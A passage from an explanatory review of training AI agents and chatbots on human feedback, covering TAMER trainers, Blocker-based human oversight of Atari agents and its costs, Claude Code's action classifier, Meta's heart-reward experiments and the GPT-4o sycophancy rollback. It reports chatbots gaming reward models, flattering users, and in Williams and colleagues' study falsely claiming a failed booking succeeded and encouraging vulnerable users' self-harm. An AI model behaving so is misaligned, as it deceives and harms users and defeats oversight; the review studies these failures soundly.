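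Averaging across trainers also cannot remove a change they all share. If they all become stricter as the agent learns, their average does too, so Pref-GUIDE still needs the five-second windows. In these games, a serious shared mistake would show up in the score, but many tasks that need human feedback have no score.

### Keeping trainers engaged

In the museum study, key presses rose early in the 15-minute session and then fell sharply. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tried to hold trainers' attention by showing them more about the agent. For a week, 51 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris online, as often as they liked. One group saw a chart of the lines cleared in each game, another saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, and a third saw no chart.

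| What trainers saw | Extra feedback compared with no chart | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| No chart | n/a | 927 |
| Lines cleared | 165% | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 390% | 645 |

Both charts made people train longer and give more feedback. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the uncertainty chart may not have harmed performance. But nearly five times as much feedback brought no visible benefit.

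This may be because the agent measured uncertainty by how far the current board was from the three most similar boards on which it had received feedback. Any key press, even a wrong one, could therefore reduce the uncertainty. Li and colleagues suspect that trainers concentrated on lowering the uncertainty bar instead of improving the agent's play. Many of them gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including some that probably taught the agent little. Trainers in the same group who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

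Knox and Stone's agents cleared an average of 66 lines by their third game. The agents in all three groups cleared far more. They used 46 numbers to describe the board instead of 22, and their trainers had more time. The low scores in the original study were therefore not a fixed limit on what people can teach a TAMER agent.

Competition can also help. Museum visitors usually trained their agents alongside family or friends, and a leaderboard showing everyone's scores improved the agents' performance. The agents that were already doing best improved the most.

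Another way to get more feedback is to prompt people for it. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot moved around them. Participants gave a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the robot kept enough distance. One group could give a rating at any time, while the other received a prompt after every third delivery.

The prompted group gave more ratings, 9.2 per person compared with 5.2, and did not report a clearly higher mental workload. But 93% of their ratings were positive, compared with 78% in the unprompted group, and their ratings were a worse guide to how safe they said they felt afterwards. A rating that is positive 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits of information, compared with at most 0.76 bits at 78%. The unprompted group's ratings could therefore carry slightly more information in total, about 4.0 bits per person compared with 3.4.

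The prompts came just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged people to approve. Coroiu and colleagues also recruited the participants from their own research institute, and the robot did not learn from the ratings. The study therefore shows how the timing of a question can affect the answers, but not how much this matters for training.

### Reading approval from faces and brain signals

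Trainers might not need to press anything if a computer could read approval from their faces. Li and colleagues filmed the museum visitors and trained a neural network to predict whether each key press was positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it. The data included more than 200,000 key presses. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The network was right 66% of the time for people who had neither a leaderboard nor instructions to use facial expressions, and 78% of the time for people who had both.

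The agents in the museum learned only from key presses. Li and colleagues later simulated training in which the network's predictions replaced the key presses. In the group with 78% accuracy, agents reached a score of around 10, compared with about 20 with the correct positive or negative signals. In the other three groups, the predictions were only a little better than random feedback.

Even this test was easier than the problem would be in practice, because the key presses marked the moments for the network to analyze. Without them, a system would also have to work out whether a smile had anything to do with the agent.

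Brain signals may be harder to confuse with unrelated emotions. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a neural network to recognise this response in recordings from 12 people. It was right between 70% and 90% of the time for most of them. A simulated robot arm then learned to carry a can past obstacles. Its reward at each step combined rewards from the task with 1 minus the estimated probability that the person had noticed an error.

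Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It succeeded in 54% when it learned from a designed reward for staying close to an ideal path, and in none when its only feedback was a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions. Results varied considerably between people and between runs.

The brain recordings came from an earlier experiment in which people watched a real robot. Nobody watched the simulated arm learn, so the recordings contain no judgement of how well it was moving. The study shows that an agent can learn from a signal with this many errors, but not that a person could train a robot just by watching it. A live test would also have to show that the brain's response remains detectable after the viewer has seen the robot make the same mistake many times.

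## The cost of labelling every action: human oversight of Atari agents

A trainer who reacts a second late can still teach an agent to search a maze, because a wrong turn does no lasting harm, but disapproval comes too late if the action could injure someone. An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to try a harmful action, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this by having a person watch every frame of the game and stop harmful actions before they took effect.

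### How the overseer blocks an action

At each step, the agent proposes an action, and a human overseer looks at it and the current screen. The overseer allows most actions, including clumsy ones. If an action would be catastrophic, which Saunders and colleagues define as unacceptable even at the start of training, the overseer replaces it with a safe one. The agent then receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.

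Each time the person blocks or allows an action, that decision becomes a label. Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict these labels from the screen and the proposed action. Once it predicted well enough on labels it had not been trained on, it took over from the person permanently. TAMER's model of the trainer also stood in for a person, but it chose the agent's actions instead of only vetoing them.

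Letting a catastrophic action through is worse than blocking a safe one, which only hinders the agent. The researchers therefore set the Blocker to stop actions even when it estimated a low risk, and relaxed this only as far as the agent needed to learn the game.

Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each of three games. A person could prevent each outcome at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up in Pong. The overseer had to recognise the danger but needed no skill at the game. Preventing a lost point in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

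The overseers were two of the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people outside the laboratory would do, although the task was simple enough that many of them probably could have done it.

### Results after about four hours of watching

The overseer watched for about four hours while the game ran slowly. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

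| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

The agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, however, the agent died 100 times per million frames with oversight, compared with 5,000 times without it. The Blocker missed situations unlike those in its training data.

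An earlier Road Runner Blocker let through 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers looked for wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting them, less than a tenth of the time they had spent producing the labels. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut deaths by a factor of 20.

The researchers also tested whether strong disapproval alone would be enough. After the initial oversight, some agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. Even after mastering the game, a Pong agent tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off its learning and made it always take its preferred action. An agent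 therefore needs the Blocker for as long as it learns.

One round of labelling can serve many agents. The same Pong Blocker also worked for agents with other designs, including one that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

### The cost formula

The overseer's total time, C, is the time per label, t, multiplied by the number of observations to label, N:

C = t × N

An observation here is a screen together with the action the agent proposes. Most observations are safe, but the Blocker also needs enough examples of catastrophes. Let K be the number of catastrophes it needs, and let ρ be the number of observations the overseer has to label for each one. Then N = ρ × K, and

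C = t × ρ × K

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. At those rates, labelling enough observations to find 120 catastrophes would take 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. That is close to the five hours that contractors needed to compare clips for one Atari game.

The ratio was as low as 166 because the agent was a beginner and kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to stay out, and the ratio rose to about 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if the agent had been this careful from the start, perhaps from practising in a similar game, the overseer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is 111 days of unbroken watching, or 67 weeks at 40 hours a week.

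Labelling therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the Blocker learns what is dangerous from the agent's own mistakes, and a safer agent makes fewer of them. Even an agent that attempts a catastrophe only once per 100,000 frames would still need a Blocker, because it would make 500 attempts in 50 million frames, which is how long the Atari agents trained on comparisons played.

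The formula also requires a guess at K. In Pong, 120 examples were enough because the forbidden zone was always in the same place. Catastrophes that take many forms need more examples, and showing that the Blocker is reliable also takes more. Even if it caught all of 120 new catastrophes, its miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Checking the estimate of a year

Saunders and colleagues also consider a harder case, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character explores a series of rooms. Suppose that walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe. The overseer would have to keep watching until the agent had reached every room with a ledge, which might have taken the algorithms of 2017 about 100 million frames. They state that this would take a person "at least a year".

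| Time per frame | Unbroken watching | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 116 days | 69 weeks |
| 0.8 seconds | 926 days (2.5 years) | 556 weeks (10.7 years) |

The paper treats 0.1 seconds as the least time a person needs to label an action. Someone labelling at that speed day and night would finish in under four months, so the estimate is too high for that extreme case. It holds for anyone who works normal hours at that speed, but it is much too low at the slower speed measured in Pong.

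### Too expensive, too fast or too rare

It can be impossible for people to label every action for several reasons, and they call for different solutions.

Labelling may cost too much. People would have to watch the careful Pong agent for about 2,700 hours, which would cost roughly $19,000 at the minimum wage assumed for the comparison study. That is far too much for Pong, but a company might pay that much to oversee a system that could hurt people, and several overseers could share the work.

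Events may also move too fast for anyone to react, and hiring more people does not solve this. Saunders and colleagues could slow the game down, which is impossible with traffic. Even where slowing is possible, it may make the agent learn too slowly to be practical. Overseeing an agent from a distance adds further delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, examines the remote staff who help self-driving cars. Companies disclosed average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

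Finally, the catastrophe may be too rare to observe. An overseer who watches an agent play the first room of Montezuma's Revenge all day learns nothing about a dangerous ledge in the twentieth room. Software agents present the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks risky actions by Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. To test the classifier, the company had a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 real cases in which the agent had dangerously overstepped its instructions.

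### Remedies and the terms they reduce

Saunders and colleagues propose six ways to make oversight affordable. Each reduces some part of the formula, and most have a drawback.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A Blocker that learns from fewer examples | K | It must still be almost perfectly reliable |
| An agent that learns from less experience | N, if the dangers appear late in training | It soon avoids known dangers, which raises ρ |
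| An agent that seeks out catastrophes early | ρ | The overseer must stop more of them, or they must be harmless |
| Asking the person only near danger or in unfamiliar situations | ρ, if only the observations a person sees count | The agent must recognise every new danger |
| Having the overseer explain why an action is catastrophic | K | Each label takes longer, which raises t |
| An agent that predicts dangers from a model of its world | K | The model must be accurate |

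*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined some of these ideas in five simulated tasks, such as steering a puck around a barrier or making a four-legged robot run past an obstacle. The agent learned a model of how its world works and used it to predict the next several steps before acting. A Blocker checked those steps for danger, and if it found any, a planning program chose a safer action.

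This also helps with dangers that nobody can avert at the last moment. In one task, the puck could change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needed 13 steps to stop from its top speed of 0.025. A Blocker that looks one step ahead would react too late. When Xu and colleagues adapted the method of Saunders and colleagues for comparison, it worked when the puck could stop at once but failed in the other four tasks. Xu and colleagues' own method brought catastrophes close to zero in the puck tasks and reduced them in the others. However, someone has to choose how far ahead it looks, which requires some understanding of the task.

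Human oversight took about three hours for the puck and a robot arm, and about five for the four-legged robot. The overseer labelled only contact with the obstacle and did not have to work out which earlier move had made it unavoidable, so each label took about 0.1 seconds, an eighth of the time it took in Pong. To lower ρ, the researchers sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle, and they hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon. Both measures are easy in a simulation, but starting a real car next to a pedestrian to collect examples would be too dangerous.

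The idea is practical for robots whose mistakes do little damage. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks such as putting a pen into a holder, with an operator who took over when the robot failed. They describe the same paradox, since the operator has less to do as the robot improves. In one example, the robot succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all positions are equally likely, it failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. Starting every attempt from that quarter would produce a failure in about one of every two attempts, instead of one in seven.

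Ankile and colleagues started some attempts where the robot had just failed and the rest in the least explored positions, so that they could still find new kinds of failure. This approach, combined with a learned estimate of which actions work best, raised final success rates on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points compared with an established method that spread its attempts evenly. The failures were mishaps such as dropped pens, and the operator could nearly always finish the task.

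### Asking for help only when necessary

An agent that knew when it was in danger could act alone the rest of the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied mathematically when this can be safe. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the probability of getting through T steps is the product

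μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks therefore add up quickly. An agent with a 99.99% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent can become almost as safe as the mentor, while the share of steps at which it asks falls towards zero, if advice about one situation remains nearly as safe in similar situations and the mentor's policy is of a kind that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks only when its situation is not close to one it has already asked about.

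The guarantee concerns the long run and does not specify how many hours a particular mentor would need. It is also relative to the mentor, so the agent may repeat the mentor's dangerous mistakes.

Self-driving taxis already work in a similar way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), nobody watches its cars continuously. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software requests advice from a remote assistant, and can reject it. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. That is roughly 340 miles for every hour an assistant was on duty.

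These numbers show how little staff time the system uses, but not how often the cars need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, for that figure, and all of them refused to give it. Remote assistants can also make mistakes. The office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from one.

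### How often people step in today

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a person controlled a robot during training on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. When an operator made the routine corrections, the figure was 54% of training steps. When two automated helpers made them, it fell to 0.77%. One helper steered the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other carried out a plan built from movements suited to the task.

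The robot needed no less help, since the helpers and the person together still controlled it for 56% of steps. Much of the work had moved to whoever prepared the helpers, and a person remained available to take over in an emergency. The 0.77% therefore measures how much the person steered and leaves out how much they have to watch, which the cost formula counts.

In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures and call for help, which could also spare people from having to watch them. Over two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with an earlier method, although ARMADA's rate started higher.

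People who step in are not always right. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots supervised simulated ones and took over when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a robot that treated every correction as right would learn many bad actions.

Software agents also need fewer interventions than before. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 per Claude Code session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, newcomers interrupted the agent in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users more often let it run without approving each step, then stopped it when something went wrong. On complex tasks, the agent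 paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. A person who reviewed just those would have far fewer actions to label. But a language model judged which actions were irreversible, and any it missed would go unreviewed.

Reviewing every action may not be safe either, because people stop paying attention. Claude Code used to ask users to approve potentially risky commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about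 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study when it made the classifier the default for many users. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

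The cost formula leaves out such lapses. If the overseer catches only a fraction q of the catastrophes, the time needed to collect K correct examples becomes

C = t × ρ × K / q

If q were 13.6%, as in this study, the overseer would have to watch about seven times as long. Pong's forbidden zone is much easier to recognise than a dangerous command, so its overseers probably had a much higher q. But q may fall as ρ rises, because someone who sees one danger in 100,000 observations gets used to approving. Every catastrophe the overseer misses happens, and it enters the Blocker's training data labelled "allowed".

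## Thumbs up and thumbs down from chatbot users

Chatbot companies get ratings from people they neither recruit nor pay. Most chatbots show a thumbs up and a thumbs down beside each answer, and some also let users add a heart. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even if few of them press a button, OpenAI gets more ratings than it could afford to buy.

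These labels are harder to interpret than those in the earlier cases. The Tetris trainers knew the goal was a high score, and the Atari contractors had written instructions. Chatbot users apply their own standards, rate an answer only when they feel like it, and see only their own conversations.

### One heart per thousand messages

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages sent by Meta's AI chatbot receive a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Someone who looks up a fact and leaves satisfied probably gives no heart, so a chatbot trained on hearts learns little about what that person wanted.

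Hearts are so rare that the presence or absence of one carries at most 0.011 bits of information per message, by the formula used earlier for key presses. A million messages would therefore supply at most about 11,000 bits. That is still plenty for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but nearly all messages get no heart, and a missing heart can mean that the answer was bad, that it was fine, or that the user never thinks of pressing anything.

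Users also see only one answer, so they cannot say whether another would have been better. Because the conversation is personal, usually nobody else rates the same answer. Pref-GUIDE could have 50 reward models vote on the same clip to cancel out one trainer's mistakes. A chatbot company has to average over different conversations instead, and hope that the mistakes are unrelated to the kind of conversation.

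### How a single thumb changes the model

The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers, so it cannot directly use a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. One solution is to train a model that predicts approval. Han and colleagues trained one, called P[Love], on a million rated and unrated messages. It uses up to ten turns of the conversation to estimate the probability that the latest answer will receive a heart. Its training uses the same kind of penalty as that of the contractors' reward model. The language model then learns to write answers that P[Love] scores highly. Hearts were so rare that the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%.

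Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, skip the separate model and train the language model on good and bad examples that need not come in pairs. KTO stands for "Kahneman-Tversky Optimization", after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly. For each rated answer y to a request x, the loss that training tries to reduce is

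L = λ − λ · σ(β(r − z₀)) after a thumbs up

L = λ − λ · σ(β(z₀ − r)) after a thumbs down

The terms have the following meanings:

- r = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) compares the probability of the answer under the model in training, π, with its probability under a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
- z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model would now give. It measures how far the model has drifted from the copy overall, and serves as the reference point.
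- σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the loss levels off.
- λ is the weight of the example. It can differ between good answers (λ_D, for "desirable") and bad ones (λ_U).

Suppose z₀ is 2 and both weights are 1. An answer has 300 words, and training has made each word about 4% more likely, so r is about 300 × ln 1.04, or 12. After a thumbs up, the loss is 1 − σ(0.1 × (12 − 2)) = 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. After a thumbs down, the loss is 0.73, and training will make the answer less likely.

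| r | Loss after a thumbs up | Loss after a thumbs down | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 62 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1% |

The last column shows how much a small change in r changes the loss, relative to the first row. When r is far from z₀, the label has almost no effect on KTO training. This limits the damage if the user hit the wrong button, but it also limits what the model learns from a correct label that contradicts it just as strongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with KTO may therefore fail to learn some difficult but necessary lessons.

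If the model made approved answers more likely merely by making a whole style of answer more likely, the reference point z₀ would rise along with r and cancel the gain. Removing z₀ lowered scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning by about four percentage points.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each good answer 10 to 15 times as heavily as each bad one. They tested this by discarding 90% of the good answers from the training data of a small language model. KTO still outperformed DPO (direct preference optimization), a common method that trains a language model on pairs of answers. In another test, they trained a model with KTO on only one answer to each request, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to a set of reference answers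 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

These results show that training does not need pairs, but they are weaker evidence about training on feedback from real users. Most of the labels came from splitting existing comparisons into a good and a bad answer, which produces much more balanced data than hearts do. If a developer counted every message without a heart as bad, each heart would need about a thousand times the weight of a message without one, far more than any weight used in these tests, and a single careless heart could distort training. KTO is still used with other kinds of labels, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual.

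### What Meta got by training for hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted whether users would return. If a new user's share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who like chatbots may be more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

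P[Love] predicted the behaviour of users as a group very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of 10,000 requests correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version. A company can therefore estimate how many hearts a new model will get before releasing it.

They then trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the weight on hearts varied. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which received at least a million requests.

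| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is clearly more than chance. The 9.7% gain could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%, and even that range is too narrow, because it was calculated as if every request were independent, although one person may send many.

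The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish several times, it repeatedly answered "Bye!"

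The goodbyes result from a failure of credit assignment. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people were thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation. P[Love] attached the heart to the last message, so the language model learned to say goodbye. Feedback from TAMER's trainers could arrive a second late, but a chatbot user's approval may refer to something many messages earlier.

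P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering unsafe conversations out of its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward, though safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. Users can report whether an answer pleased them, but other judges had to assess whether it was true or safe.

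The labels were free, but one round of training on them occupied 256 high-end graphics processors for one to two days. In the 2017 Atari experiments, by contrast, human labour cost more than computing.

### Why CharacterFlywheel stopped short of optimising thumbs

A later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), reached a more cautious conclusion. It describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use these characters more often and for longer. The model's main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The team also built models to predict whether users would, for example, continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs up or down, or add a heart.

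Predicted thumbs up looked promising at first, because they mostly agreed with the annotators about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely approve of a clarifying question, even a useful one, and give the thumbs up to the final answer instead. The prediction model therefore favours long answers over questions.
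- **Ending bias.** Users tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when messages are full of thanks and good wishes, so the model comes to favour flattery.
- **Unequal ratios.** The balance of thumbs up and down differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what a good answer is.
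- **Confusing context.** The model gives too much weight to signs that the user was already happy before the latest answer.

In the earlier Meta study, follow-up questions disappeared and goodbyes became more common, which fits the first two biases. Collecting more labels would not remove any of the four biases, because they come from when and why people press the button.

A failed release made the team even more careful. Version 12 was meant to be more engaging, and a reward model trained on user conversations rated its answers above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time. For successful versions, the figure was usually between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with the company's own testers, rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, the share of people who used the characters hardly changed (+0.05%), but they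 used them 2.9% less. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

Version 12 had learned to score well on one reward model in ways that people did not like. Since then, the team has treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The failure shows that an agent can exploit a model of human judgement even when the judges are trained. It is not evidence that thumbs are worse than other signals, because these reward models predicted annotators' preferences.

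Such habits may not come only from the reward. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The language model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

In the end, the team used predicted thumbs only for rejection sampling. The system generates several answers to a request, ranks them using the predictions, and trains the language model to imitate the best one if it is good enough. Because the model learns only from answers that it or a related model would already give, it is less likely to drift toward strange ones.

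The two Meta studies disagree less than they seem to. Han and colleagues also trained their model on the best of four sampled answers, and it still learned to add needless goodbyes when hearts had a large weight. Training this way makes a model slower to exploit a flawed signal, but the signal's weight also matters.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This behaviour, telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful, is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval by exploiting the quirks of human evaluators instead of giving better answers.

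The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

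The thumbs were therefore one of several possible causes. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem, and that memory sometimes made it worse. It called this an early assessment and did not say how heavily it had weighted the thumbs reward or how the same model behaved when trained without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs.

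Several checks should have caught the problem before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None was part of the release process |

The user trial could hardly have been an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same signal the update had been trained to increase. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

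The expert testers had the best evidence, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on positive numbers from users over the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

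People disagree about whether better checks are enough. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI maintains that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right, because most of the failures at Meta and OpenAI came from training a model to get praise, and a company can use complaints to find faults without training a model to optimize for either rating.

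### A warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, a study had shown that such training could have much worse results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model with KTO on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, played by other language models. Before this, the model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations.

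Within a few rounds, the model learned to win approval in harmful ways. When users wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them. When they asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme views. In another test, it had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to disapprove if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip.

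In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users vulnerable. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their self-destructive plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. If those 2% switched from thumbs down to thumbs up as a result, the overall approval rate would rise by two percentage points, and the change would look like an improvement.

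Neither of two remedies worked well. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Removing problematic conversations from the training data with a language model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

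The experiment made vulnerable users easy for the model to identify, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real users seldom introduce themselves that way. Williams and colleagues also concede that their test about advice on harmful actions was unrealistic. The study shows that approval can teach targeted manipulation, but it did not measure how often this happens with real users. People noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days because it was so general, whereas a model that flattered one user in fifty would be much harder to catch.

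### What written replies are worth

Users also react in words. They write "that's wrong", repeat the request more precisely or ask for a specific change, such as a label on the y-axis. These replies are far more common than thumbs and can identify the mistake, so they might overcome the main weakness of a simple thumbs up or down. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from them.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 109 real conversations. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare and a poor guide to quality. On one site where people test chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, because many users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

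Finding the feedback automatically was also difficult. In complete conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Liu and colleagues still used it to collect thousands of examples for training two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. They compared three ways of using the replies. The first, KTO, used only whether each reply was positive or negative. In the other two, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer wherever a user had complained, and the small models learned to imitate the new answers. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint in one of these methods but not in the other.

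| Training on WildChat conversations | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Longer tasks: Vicuna | Longer tasks: Mistral |
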